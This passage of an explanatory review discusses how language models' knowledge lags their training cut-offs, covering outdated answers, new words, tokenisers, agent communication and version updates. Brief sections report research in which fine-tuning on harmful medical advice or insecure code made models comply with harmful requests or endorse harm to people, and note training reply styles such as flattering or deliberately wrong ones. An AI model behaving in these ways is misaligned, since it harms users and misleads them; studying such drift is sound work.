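The last column matters to any agent that relies on another's answers. After its break, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the questions, and a partner agent can react to a refusal. Gemma 3 4B declined only 13% after its own break, but its average score was 0.14 out of 2, so most of its answers were wrong. An answer can also be out of date without looking time-sensitive. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre need intervention. It showed no sign of doubt but relied on older, less protective American thresholds. The European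 Union had made that value its limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cut-off.

A drop in the scores can also reflect refusals rather than missing knowledge. Developers may fine-tune a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even though its pre-training text covered some of them.

Claude Sonnet 4's scores drop on questions dated from February 2023 and drop again on those from December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training text may end at the first date, with selective additions after it. But at least eleven models from nine developers show a drop within the same two weeks of February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have chosen such similar cutoffs independently. They may all have used a source of web text that has less material from then on, or the questions may have become harder. Harder questions are a somewhat less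 likely explanation, because Grok 4 and GPT-4o show no drop at that point. Either way, the early drop is weak evidence about how any one developer trained its model.

Researchers who can see a model's token probabilities have other ways to date its training data. Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared dated versions of the same Wikipedia articles to find the version a model predicts best. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this method against their verb-tense test on 13 base models, which are models without fine-tuning. On average, the tense test missed the developers' dates by 0.85 years and the Wikipedia method missed them by 2.71 years. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data end in December 2023, the tense test gave 2022 and the Wikipedia method gave May 2019.

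The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method. Web crawls contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles, so a model trained on them may reproduce the 2019 versions best. May 2019 would then be a reasonable effective cut-off for Wikipedia's content, though a bad estimate of when the training data end. The tense test can err in the other direction, because it measures a single association, and a model can switch tense at 2023 while lacking information about most of that year's events.

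No single date describes a model's coverage of every subject. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) asked nine models about notable events in 22 countries. For events before 2023, which all the models' training data should cover, accuracy for nine of the countries was still at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. Accuracy tended to be higher for countries with larger economies (rank correlation 0.73). A company that uses an older model in a less-documented country is therefore likely to find gaps in the model's knowledge of events from well before the cut-off.

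### How the age of a word affects its definition

New words are useful for studying this lag because researchers can estimate when each one first appeared. Kim and colleagues collected 4,271 Korean coinages and dated them by their earliest known use. They asked 21 models to define the 2,504 coinages from 2020 or later, giving only the word. Another model graded the answers, and only full matches counted as correct.

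Scores begin to fall for words that appeared years before a model's training cut-off. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training data run to February 2026, correctly defined 71% of the words in Korean lexicographers' annual report from 2020, 62% of those from 2022 and 41% of those from 2024. GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, defined 33%, 20% and 8%. Comparing the cut-off dates would therefore not reveal that the two models differ greatly even on words that had been in use for more than three years when GPT-4o's training data ended.

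Kim and colleagues report that five models they followed over time correctly defined between 13% and 30% of words from each model's own cut-off year. Some of the 21 models in the study scored lower, with Solar Pro 4 defining about 1% of such words and EXAONE 4.5 about 4%.

Older words have had more time to accumulate mentions, but frequency did not explain the whole effect of age in five models from 2025 and 2026. Kim and colleagues fitted both factors together and found that more mentions predicted better definitions. Among words with equal numbers of mentions, each additional year of age still added about 3.5 percentage points. If that rate were constant, a five-year-old word would have an advantage of about 17 points over a new one mentioned equally often.

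It is unclear why age should matter separately from the number of mentions. Dictionaries and explanatory articles take time to appear, so a model may learn more about an older word from the same number of mentions. Age may also be a proxy for mentions the researchers missed, because they counted mentions in their own corpora rather than in the models' training data.

The benchmark also covers only words with a new form. An old word with a new sense, or an old name with a new bearer, may well be harder, because the model already associates it with something else. Kim and colleagues also asked models how a word had been formed, for example by blending two others, and then asked again with the correct definition supplied. The definition raised the commercial models' average accuracy by 10.8 points for words newer than the cut-off, but by only 3.3 points for older words. With the definition,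 the models did slightly worse on the older words than on the newer ones. This is only indirect evidence that old associations are hard to correct, because the task tests how words are formed, not what they mean.

### When the older answer wins

A model can also give an outdated answer although its training text contained the newer one. If a company had one chief executive for ten years and another for the last year before the cut-off, both names are in the text, and the first is likely to appear far more often. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, call the resulting failure parametric temporal conflict. ("Parametric" refers to the model's parameters, another name for its weights.)

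They took 8,746 changes of office-holder from Wikidata, a public database of facts. All the changes took place between 2010 and 2024, and the posts were those of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. For each one they put two questions to a model. One asked who *is* the holder of the post, and the other began "As of", followed by a date in the newer holder's term. They did not let the model write freely, but compared the probabilities it gave to the two names. A case is a conflict if

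P(older name | plain question) > P(newer name | plain question)

and the order clearly reverses when the question includes the date. The researchers also excluded cases in which the newer name remained very improbable even with the date, since the model had probably not learned it.

The researchers then tried several ways of making the newer name win in the conflicts they had found:

| Model | Conflicts, as a share of cases with a recoverable newer name | Newer name wins with a date prefix | Newer name wins with an instruction to be up to date | Answer flips when one layer is patched |
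|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.1% | 61% | 42% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.1% | 78% | 28% | 85% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 8.5% | 79% | 15% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% | 81% | 19% | 82% |

Conflicts are a minority even among cases where the newer name can be recovered. They were most frequent for heads of state, reaching 23.5% in one model.

Placing "In" and a date before the plain question recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. Hossain and colleagues tested this only on known conflicts, which they had selected because a differently worded date cue recovered the newer name, so a high success rate is partly a result of the selection. They also tried to detect conflicts from the model's internal state, but the detector scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. When the models wrote their answers freely, none of the fixes consistently produced the newer name.

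An operator who can't detect conflicts could still put the date before every question. This seems fairly safe, since the prefix left 93% to 98% of answers unchanged when there was no conflict. But the researchers always used a date from the newer holder's term. A deployed agent would receive the current date, which is later than its training text, and the experiment doesn't show whether that works as well.

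Telling the model to answer with the most up-to-date fact worked much less well than giving it a date. The word "current" helps only if the model links it to the right year, and van Adrichem and colleagues found that this link is hard to change. They fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model with a statement of the current year in its instructions, then tested it with 351 different stated years. When they asked for the year directly, the model gave the stated one 94.6% of the time, but its verbs switched tense at that year only 1.7% of the time. The best of the other models they tested reached 53.3% on the tense test. An agent could therefore report the year correctly and still write about last year as if it were in the future.

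The last column of the table comes from activation patching, which copies a model's internal state at one layer from one run into another. Hossain and colleagues ran a model on the dated question, copied its state at the question's last token, and inserted that state while the model processed the plain question. At the most effective layer, this flipped the answer in 72% to 85% of conflicts.

They conclude that the preference for the older name is located in an identifiable range of upper layers. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the most effective layer in Llama was the last one. Copying the internal state there nearly copies the output, so a changed answer is little evidence of where the preference arises. Another test shifts the internal state by a fixed amount in the average direction that the date cue shifts it. This recovered the newer name in 29% to 62% of conflicts,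 compared with 18% to 31% for a random change of the same size. That is better evidence for a specific preference, although the random changes succeeded often enough to suggest that the model only slightly favors one name over the other in many of these conflicts.

The four models also had conflicts on mostly different facts. Of the 1,287 cases that were a conflict in at least one model, only six were a conflict in all four. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts and the two Qwen models shared 38, but Mistral and Llama had many more conflicts overall. As a share of the shorter list in each pair, the overlaps are nearly equal, at 40% and 38%. The difference in counts is therefore weak evidence for Hossain and colleagues' cautious suggestion that models trained on text from similar periods resemble each other more than models with the same design. The small overlap matters more to anyone who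 runs several models, because a list of corrections compiled for one model will miss most of another's conflicts.

### Models whose training text ends in 1913 or 1930

Some researchers have trained models only on old text, which widens the gap between the models' usage and today's. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on about 54 billion tokens of books, parliamentary debates, court records and other English text from 1700 to 1913, and built its tokeniser from the same text. They also took the fine-tuning answers from historical documents, because answers written by a modern model would have introduced modern usage. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie-1930, whose training text ends in 1930.

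To compare the models with later history, Luo and colleagues gave them short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 and measured how improbable each model found the wording:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) ÷ length of the description in bytes.

For example, a 100-byte description with a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰ scores 0.8 bits per byte. The historical models' scores began to rise around their cut-offs and stayed higher for later events, while Llama 3.1 8B's scores remained roughly flat. Talkie-1930's increase was particularly strong for events from the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off, according to a passage from its makers' announcement in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*.

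When Luo and colleagues asked about particular events, the fine-tuned Talkie-1930 correctly described 34.5% of those before its cut-off, with the right year, and almost none of the later ones. TypewriterLM's best version did so for only 6.2% of the events before 1913, so its failure to describe later events is weaker evidence than Talkie-1930's that its training text didn't mention them.

Both models produced some facts from after their cut-off dates. Talkie-1930 correctly identified the American president of 1936. TypewriterLM gave answers that reflected the foundation of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the TypewriterLM answers to long-running publications. The library catalogue dated each volume by the year its series began, so later volumes passed the filter. Since a team that tried to exclude everything after 1913 still let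 in text about a 1964 law, the cut-off dates of ordinary models are probably approximate too. A model may know scattered facts from after its cut-off and lack some from before it.

The models also differ in how well they handle prose from another period. Luo and colleagues used a modern model to rewrite everyday multiple-choice questions in the style and setting of an earlier age, so that "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth. On the rewritten questions, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The rewritten set was smaller than the original, so the two sets are not perfectly comparable, but the opposite changes suggest that each model does better with wording that resembles its training text.

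A model with an early cut-off can still learn more than one sense of a word. Luo and colleagues tested TypewriterLM, whose training text covers two centuries, on words whose use changed during the nineteenth century because of industrialisation. In this preliminary test, the model could produce both the earlier and the industrial senses. A present-day model will probably also learn both senses of a word that changed shortly before its cut-off, but it will have far fewer examples of the new sense.

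### Does the order of the training text matter?

The models in all these comparisons received different text, so the comparisons cannot show path-dependence in Page's strict sense. Sweeney and *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* reported order effects, but not on the meaning of terms.

Results from the two training stages of OLMo 2 suggest that text seen late in training has more influence than its volume alone would give it. After the second stage, both models switched tense at a later year than before, at about the year that the second stage's text implies. If only the total amount of text mattered, the larger first stage should have kept the switch close to its earlier date.

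Van Adrichem and colleagues did not vary the order of the two stages or count them together, so the volume argument is untested. The most recent training also does not always override earlier training. When they fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model on examples with all the years moved forward by 200, it named 2223 as the current year when asked, but it still switched verb tense at 2022.

Researchers could test the effect of training order directly by training two copies of a model on the same older and newer collections of text, in opposite orders. They would have to keep the rest of the training schedule identical, because developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training, which also affects how much the last text counts. They could then compare the year at which each copy switches tense and the names each gives for posts that changed hands between the two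 collections. If the copies differed, two developers could train on identical text and still produce models that have the same stated cut-off date but disagree about who currently holds an office.

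## What does a tokeniser do to words coined after it was built?

Developers fix a tokeniser's list of tokens before pre-training begins, so a word coined afterwards has no token of its own, and the tokeniser splits it into shorter pieces. There is little evidence that a model understands a word less well the more pieces it is split into.

### Byte-pair encoding on a tiny corpus

Byte-pair encoding chooses each merge by counting pairs of neighbouring units, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes. Suppose the corpus consists of "log" five times, "dog" three times and "low" twice, and the developers want three tokens beyond the single letters.

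1. The pair "o" + "g" occurs 8 times, in "log" and "dog". The pair "l" + "o" occurs 7 times, in "log" and "low", and the other pairs are rarer. The algorithm merges "o" and "g" into "og".
2. The commonest pair is now "l" + "og", with 5 occurrences, which becomes "log".
3. The commonest remaining pair is "d" + "og", with 3 occurrences, which becomes "dog".

The developers then freeze the list. To split new text, the tokeniser breaks it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, as *Task-Centric Acceleration of Small-Language Models* (2026) explains. If people later coin "vlog" for a video diary, the first merge gives "v" + "l" + "og" and the second gives "v" + "log". The third doesn't apply, so the word becomes two tokens.

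Now suppose the developers build a new tokeniser of the same size from a newer corpus, which also contains "vlog" six times. The winning pairs are "o" + "g" (14 occurrences), "l" + "og" (11) and "v" + "log" (6). The two lists split words as follows:

| Word | Older list | Newer list |
|---|---|---|
| log | log | log |
| dog | dog | d + og |
| vlog | v + log | vlog |
| yeet | y + e + e + t | y + e + e + t |

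The tokeniser's list has room for only three merged tokens, so "vlog" gains a token and "dog" loses one. "Yeet", slang for throwing something, contains none of the merged pairs, so the tokeniser splits it into letters. Real lists are much longer (Llama 3.1's has 128,256 entries), and many start from single bytes, which lets the tokeniser split any new word into tokens it already has.

A model with the older tokeniser can still learn what "vlog" means, as "v" followed by "log", if its training text contains the word. Developers can also extend an old list. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) proposes splitting newer text with the existing tokeniser, counting the pairs of adjacent tokens, and adding the resulting merges to the end of the list. In the example, "vlog" would become a fourth merged token and "dog" would keep its place. The model would then need further training because it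 has never processed the new token.

### More pieces, better definitions

Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms*, collected 2,505 English words and phrases that emerged between about 2020 and 2023, and called the collection NEO-BENCH. They sorted these into words for new concepts ("long covid"), blends of existing parts ("doomscrolling") and existing words with a new sense ("ice", for petrol or diesel cars that occupy charging spots). GPT-4 was the strongest of the models they tested, all of which are now several generations old.

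The tokeniser of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta, split the words for new concepts into the shortest tokens, averaging 2.36 characters. Tokens averaged 2.98 characters for the blends and 3.24 for the old words with new senses.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/N).

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it is 50 if the model gives every token a probability of one in fifty. Zheng, Ritter and Xu put each new word into a gap in a passage, did the same with 5,000 common words, and ranked them all from lowest to highest perplexity. On average, the new words ranked 463rd, while older words chosen to fit the same gaps ranked 45th. Words for new concepts ranked 226 places worse than the other new words, but models produced 8.8% more correct definitions and 21.5%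 more good translations for the new-concept words.

This result counts against the guess that finer splitting means poorer understanding, but it doesn't show that splitting is harmless, because the groups differ in other ways. Many of the blends were obscure, and blends made up 76.8% of the new words searched for too rarely to have a trend line on Google. The words for new concepts may have done better because more people had written about them.

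Perplexity also depends on the tokeniser. To allow for this, researchers often divide a text's improbability by its length in bytes, as Luo and colleagues did with their historical models. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this correction is incomplete. An untrained model that gives all V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability scores

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × log₂ V.

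Suppose one tokeniser has 1,024 tokens and splits a 100-byte passage into 45 of them, while another has 65,536 and splits it into 25. Two models that have learned nothing, and so give every token equal probability, would score 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 bits per byte with the first tokeniser and 0.25 × 16 = 4.0 with the second.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also examined trained models that shared one basic design and the same training documents but had 85 different tokenisers. The correlation between bits per byte and task scores was −0.30 on maths problems and +0.02 on a grammar test. It would be close to −1 if fewer bits per byte reliably meant a better model. So when an older and a newer model have different tokenisers, a gap between their scores on a new word is weak evidence of which understands it better. This problem affects Luo and colleagues' main finding less, because that finding concerns how each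 model's own score rises after its cut-off.

### The same words in unusual pieces

A more direct test keeps the words the same and changes only how they are split. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 20 benchmarks on three models fine-tuned to follow instructions, first with the text split at random into smaller pieces than usual, then with it split into single characters.

| Model | Performance kept with random splits | Performance kept with single characters |
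|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Splitting words into smaller tokens helped with some tasks that depend on spelling. When Llama received words split into single characters, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 66.5% to 73.5%.

Base models could not write fluently after such input. When asked for a recipe, one began, "I aam glade tio hear", though its reply still showed some grasp of the request. According to the researchers, both base and instruction-tuned models process the unusual splits as though they were misspellings. A base model continues in the same style, whereas an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer in normal prose.

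Most words in these benchmarks were presumably familiar to the models, which could use the pieces to recover what they had already learned. A model may have learned nothing about a word from after its cut-off. The experiment shows only that unusual splitting by itself does fairly little harm to a capable instruction-tuned model's performance, and mainly in English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports larger losses for some models across a range of languages. On average, Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its performance, Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. Models were more sensitive in languages whose words the tokeniser already splits into more pieces.

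### Old words with new senses

In NEO-BENCH, old words with new senses had the longest tokens and the lowest perplexity, but models defined and translated them correctly least often. The models tended to give a word's most common meaning or translate it literally.

A tokeniser doesn't separate a word's new meaning from its old ones. It gives "log" the same token whether the word means a piece of wood, a ship's record or something people began to call a log last month. A model learns a wholly new word only from texts about the new thing, but when an old word gains a new meaning, the few recent texts that use that meaning compete with years of earlier ones, as in the conflicts over office-holders that Hossain and colleagues describe.

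A phrase made of familiar words can mislead a model in the same way. An "angel shot" is a code that tells a bartender a customer isn't safe and needs help. One model in Zheng, Ritter and Xu's tests defined it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream.

Surrounding text can reveal the new sense. The models did well at choosing these old words to fill a gap in a passage, although that may partly be because familiar words are probable choices anyway. When the whole instruction is "Pay the Corvane invoice", there is no surrounding text to use.

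New words are still difficult for recent models. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on new Chinese expressions, and the best one defined 67.74% of them correctly. Knowing what an expression means is also partly separate from handling its form. For some kinds of expression, models could explain the meaning but gave a word of similar meaning instead of the form the expression came from.

### Tokens that the model rarely met in training

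A word can also cause problems because it *has* its own token. If a string is common in the text used to build the tokeniser but rare in the model's training text, it gets a token, but training hardly adjusts that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the first step of processing. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), this mismatch produces "glitch tokens", which make a model's output erratic.

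Program code is one source of such strings. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens it examined in StarCoder2, a coding model. Using an old tokeniser with much newer training text could make the mismatch worse, since some names will have gone out of use since the tokeniser was built.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten models by asking each model to repeat the string, spell it and count its characters. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of entries failed at least one test. This is a broad definition of failure, because 15% to 29% of the failing entries, depending on the model, failed only the counting test, and a model may use a word correctly while miscounting its letters. A more worrying example is "fortawesome", which the model described as an icon library when the name contained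 a space but as a fort-building game when it did not.

Tang and colleagues tried to repair each faulty token by replacing it with other tokens that spell the same string, searching for the sequence that worked best. This fixed 85.1% of the faulty tokens on average. In five of the models, accuracy on questions, copying and code completion involving such strings rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. Splitting the strings into more tokens therefore improved how the models handled them, but the choice of tokens mattered. Splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54% in the three models where the researchers tried it.

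The faults depend on the model as well as the tokeniser. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B have same-sized vocabularies from the same tokeniser family, yet 22,026 entries failed in the smaller model and 15,878 in the larger. Operators would have to rebuild the table of repairs whenever they changed the model's weights, even if they kept the tokeniser.

### When agents have different tokenisers

Differences between tokenisers matter little when agents exchange plain text. Software converts the sender's tokens back into characters, and the receiver's tokeniser splits those characters using its own list. An older agent can write "vlog" as "v" + "log", and a newer one will receive it as a single token. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, note that deployed multi-agent systems communicate almost exclusively in natural language.

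The tokeniser would matter a great deal if agents sent each other the positions of tokens in their lists. In the example above, the third merged token is "dog" in the older list and "vlog" in the newer one, so an agent with the newer list would read the older agent's "dog" as "vlog". Agents with the same tokeniser could exchange positions safely.

Some researchers want agents to exchange internal vectors instead of words. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that putting an internal state into words loses information, because many different states can lead to the same sentence. They offer no experiment of their own on how much this matters. Vectors can also save time, because the sender doesn't have to write out a message token by token.

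When models exchange vectors, they usually exchange those in their key-value caches. For each token it processes, a model stores a key vector and a value vector in each of many parallel channels at every layer, and uses them to process later tokens. Liu and colleagues split the evidence for a question between two models. They kept both models frozen and trained a separate translator that used one model's cache to adjust the other's.

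The experiment covered all nine sender–receiver pairings of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model, including three that joined a model to a copy of itself. Across five sets of questions, the average score was 52.4 with the translator and 48.9 when the models exchanged text, though text did better on one set. The two methods tied when Qwen sent to Gemma, which has a different tokeniser.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, explain why a translator is usually necessary for one model to use another's cache. Copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, but different models learn different representations, so their caches can be incompatible even when the dimensions match. When the tokenisers differ, Chen and colleagues train the translator on positions where tokens from both models end at the same character. If one tokeniser splits "vlog" into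 "v" and "log" and the other keeps it whole, the only such position in the word is after the "g".

*Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the two models' caches without a trained translator. Its method requires caches of the same dimensions, and the researchers tested it only on Qwen3 models, which share a tokeniser.

Liu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used reasoning and question-answering tasks. Neither team tested words whose use had changed between the models' training dates. An older agent's vectors for "Corvane" might carry the name's association with couriers. That could help a newer agent work out which firm the sender meant, or mislead it about who now uses the name. A text message at least leaves a record that a person can check.

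### Adding one word to a frozen model

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposed a way to teach a model a new word without changing its existing weights. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested it in more depth. In the second paper, the researchers add one token to the vocabulary and start its embedding as a copy of the embedding for a neutral word, such as "accurate". They then train only the new embedding, using requests that end with "Give me a [new token] answer", each paired with a reply of the desired kind.

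The researchers used Gemma 3 4B and tried seven kinds of reply, such as short, flattering or deliberately wrong ones. They measured how far the new word moved the model from its ordinary behaviour towards the training replies:

share of gap closed = (score with new word − ordinary score) ÷ (score of training replies − ordinary score).

The model's replies ordinarily averaged 42.9 sentences, while the single-sentence training replies averaged 1.2. The new word for single-sentence replies closed 98% of that gap, which works out to replies of about two sentences. The average across all seven new words was 92%, although the word for long replies closed only 36% of its gap.

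Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that neologism learning worked better than LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains relatively few parameters, when both used the same data and settings. Those settings may not suit both methods equally well, so the result doesn't establish which is better when each uses its own best settings.

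These words control the style or subject of a reply. Neither team reports using this method to teach a model about a new firm or product, so it is unclear how well one embedding could store the facts about Tarnwell.

Another model can't use the new token directly. Its vocabulary has no such entry, and even the model that learned the token can't write it, because Hewitt and colleagues allow it only in the input. Copying the embedding would not solve the problem. The effect of those numbers depends on the weights that process them, and the other model's embeddings may have a different length. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by representing a new token as a weighted sum of the embeddings the model already has:

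e_new = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + α_T e_T.

A model with different embeddings would get a different vector from the same weights α, even if its vocabulary were identical.

The training examples are easier to share, because developers could use the same requests and replies to train a separate embedding for each model. A strong model may need only a few examples in its context. Ten worked quite well with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much less well with Gemma.

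An ordinary word can sometimes carry a new meaning from one model to another. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the token for single-sentence replies, it gave "lack". They then asked the unmodified Gemma for "a lack answer", and its replies shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 on average. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Both models treated "lack" as meaning "brief", which a person reading the request would have had no reason to infer. Google makes both models, so the word may not work this way in others.

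## How do fine-tuning and version updates change the use of a term?

Teaching a model one new token doesn't change its existing weights. Developers more often do change the weights, by fine-tuning a model or releasing a new version. Either can change what a model calls "harmful" or "relevant", even if ordinary English usage stays the same. The experiments in this section also test each model separately.

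### The same definition with a different boundary

Suppose two companies fine-tune copies of one model to screen questions sent to a health assistant. In its training examples, the first company labels a question "harmful" if the answer could injure someone who misused it. The second company uses that label only if the person asking seems to want to hurt someone.

| Question | First company's label | Second company's label |
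|---|---|---|
| What is a normal adult dose of paracetamol? | not harmful | not harmful |
| How much paracetamol damages the liver? | harmful | not harmful |
| Which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed? | harmful | not harmful |
| How can I poison my neighbour's dog? | harmful | harmful |

If asked to define "harmful", both models would probably still answer "likely to cause injury", because neither set of examples contained a definition. Training changed how likely each model is to apply the label to questions that resemble its examples.

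The models contradict each other only on questions like those in the middle rows, so they disagree more often when users send more of these questions. Comparing cut-off dates would not reveal this difference, because the two copies have the same training text and tokeniser.

Fine-tuning on one subject can also change how a model responds to requests about others. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Training on harmful advice made the models comply with harmful requests far more often than training on correct advice did.

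One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. When reasoning was off, its answers shifted steadily as the share of harmful training advice rose, but when reasoning was on, they hardly changed until that share reached 90%. Two agents with identical weights could therefore treat the same request differently if their operators chose different reasoning settings.

Kaplan counted refusals, but a fine-tuned model might still classify a request as harmful and comply anyway. To find out whether its use of "harmful" had changed, one would have to ask it to label the requests without answering them.

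### Adding new facts

Fine-tuning can also supply facts a model lacks, for example that Corvane is now an insurer. *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of such updates. The researchers compared successive snapshots of Wikipedia and continued to train GPT-2 only on the text that had changed. When combined with methods that protect older knowledge, this worked about as well as training on each whole snapshot and took much less computation.

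In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying how many of the answers it could already give. The model learned unfamiliar answers more slowly than familiar ones. As it eventually learned the unfamiliar answers, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

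A model may fail to use a fact learned through fine-tuning when it answers related questions. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning on a set of facts with putting the same facts in the context. Models generally handled reversed statements and simple inferences better when the facts were in the context. So a model fine-tuned on "Corvane belongs to Halden Group" might complete that sentence correctly but fail to name Corvane when asked what Halden Group owns. Adding such inferences to the training examples improved the fine-tuned models' performance.

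Model editing changes selected weights directly so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, checked whether facts that follow from an edit changed as well. Often they did not, and simply stating the new fact in the context worked better than the editing methods. An edited model might call Corvane an insurer and still offer to track a parcel. (Removing old knowledge, such as an outdated software function, is a separate problem called unlearning.)

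A model can also apply new information where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found that after a model was trained on a new text, key words from that text could appear in unrelated answers. The effect was stronger for words to which the model had assigned a lower probability in that text before training.

Fine-tuning can damage more than a model's factual accuracy. Kaplan cites a 2025 experiment in which Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code. On unrelated questions, 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, such as endorsing harm to people, compared with 0.07% before fine-tuning. The rate was low, but tests of only the models' code would have missed the change.

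Adding a fact to an older agent does not make it equivalent to a newer model trained on many texts about the same change. If someone knows which fact is missing, putting it in the agent's context is usually the safer fix.

### When the new version gets an old answer wrong

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

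number of negative flips ÷ number of cases the old version got right.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured how often a newer model fails a question that the older version answered correctly. They tested small open models on multiple-choice questions, maths and programming, and focused on five updates within the same model family. For instance, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but Qwen3 answered the howler monkey.

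That update raised accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions by 2.1 percentage points. But the new version got 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly wrong, a negative flip rate of 29.3%. For accuracy to rise by that much, it must have corrected about 428 others. The two versions therefore gave different answers to at least 793 questions, or 26% of the set. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the old version answered only about four in ten questions correctly and may have guessed some of those.

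Across the five updates and six sets of tasks, the rate ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. The highest rate came from an update that slightly raised accuracy on the same maths problems.

Sheng and Lu then looked for signals that would identify the flips without anyone checking the answers. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a randomly chosen flip above a case that had not flipped, so 0.5 is chance. On the 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the new version's low confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 among those the old version had answered correctly, but operators usually don't know which those are. On all the questions, it scored 0.59 to 0.63.

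For programming and harder maths, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same answer often added useful information. No signal was best for every task and update. Flips were not simply the old version's least confident answers, especially in programming.

An operator could send the riskiest requests back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one programming test and fell by 0.3 in one maths test, because the old version also fails on some requests that the new one gets right. This keeps both versions in service, so how a term is interpreted could depend on which version receives the request.

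### When is a passage "relevant"?

None of those tests measures how a model uses a term, but *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) comes closer. The researchers asked successive versions of six model lines, drawn from Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama, to grade passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. They then compared these grades with those of human assessors. A regression is a passage on which the older version matched the human grade and the newer one did not.

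They used two sets of instructions. With the first, the model reads descriptions of the grades and assigns one directly. With the second, a rubric, the model rates how well the passage answers several questions about the query, and these ratings determine the grade. The oldest version in each model line wrote the questions, and all later versions used the same ones.

| Update | Instructions | Regressions, share of all passages | Regressions, approximate share of the older version's correct grades |
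|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | direct | 4.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | rubric | 11.5% | 24% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | direct | 28.0% | 48% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | rubric | 11.5% | 26% |

Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, but this is inconsistent with their results. The share of correct grades fell 21 points, from about 58% to 37%, whereas losing 28% of the correct grades would lower it by only about 16 points. The last column of the table therefore divides the regressions by the older version's share of correct grades, averaged over the two datasets.

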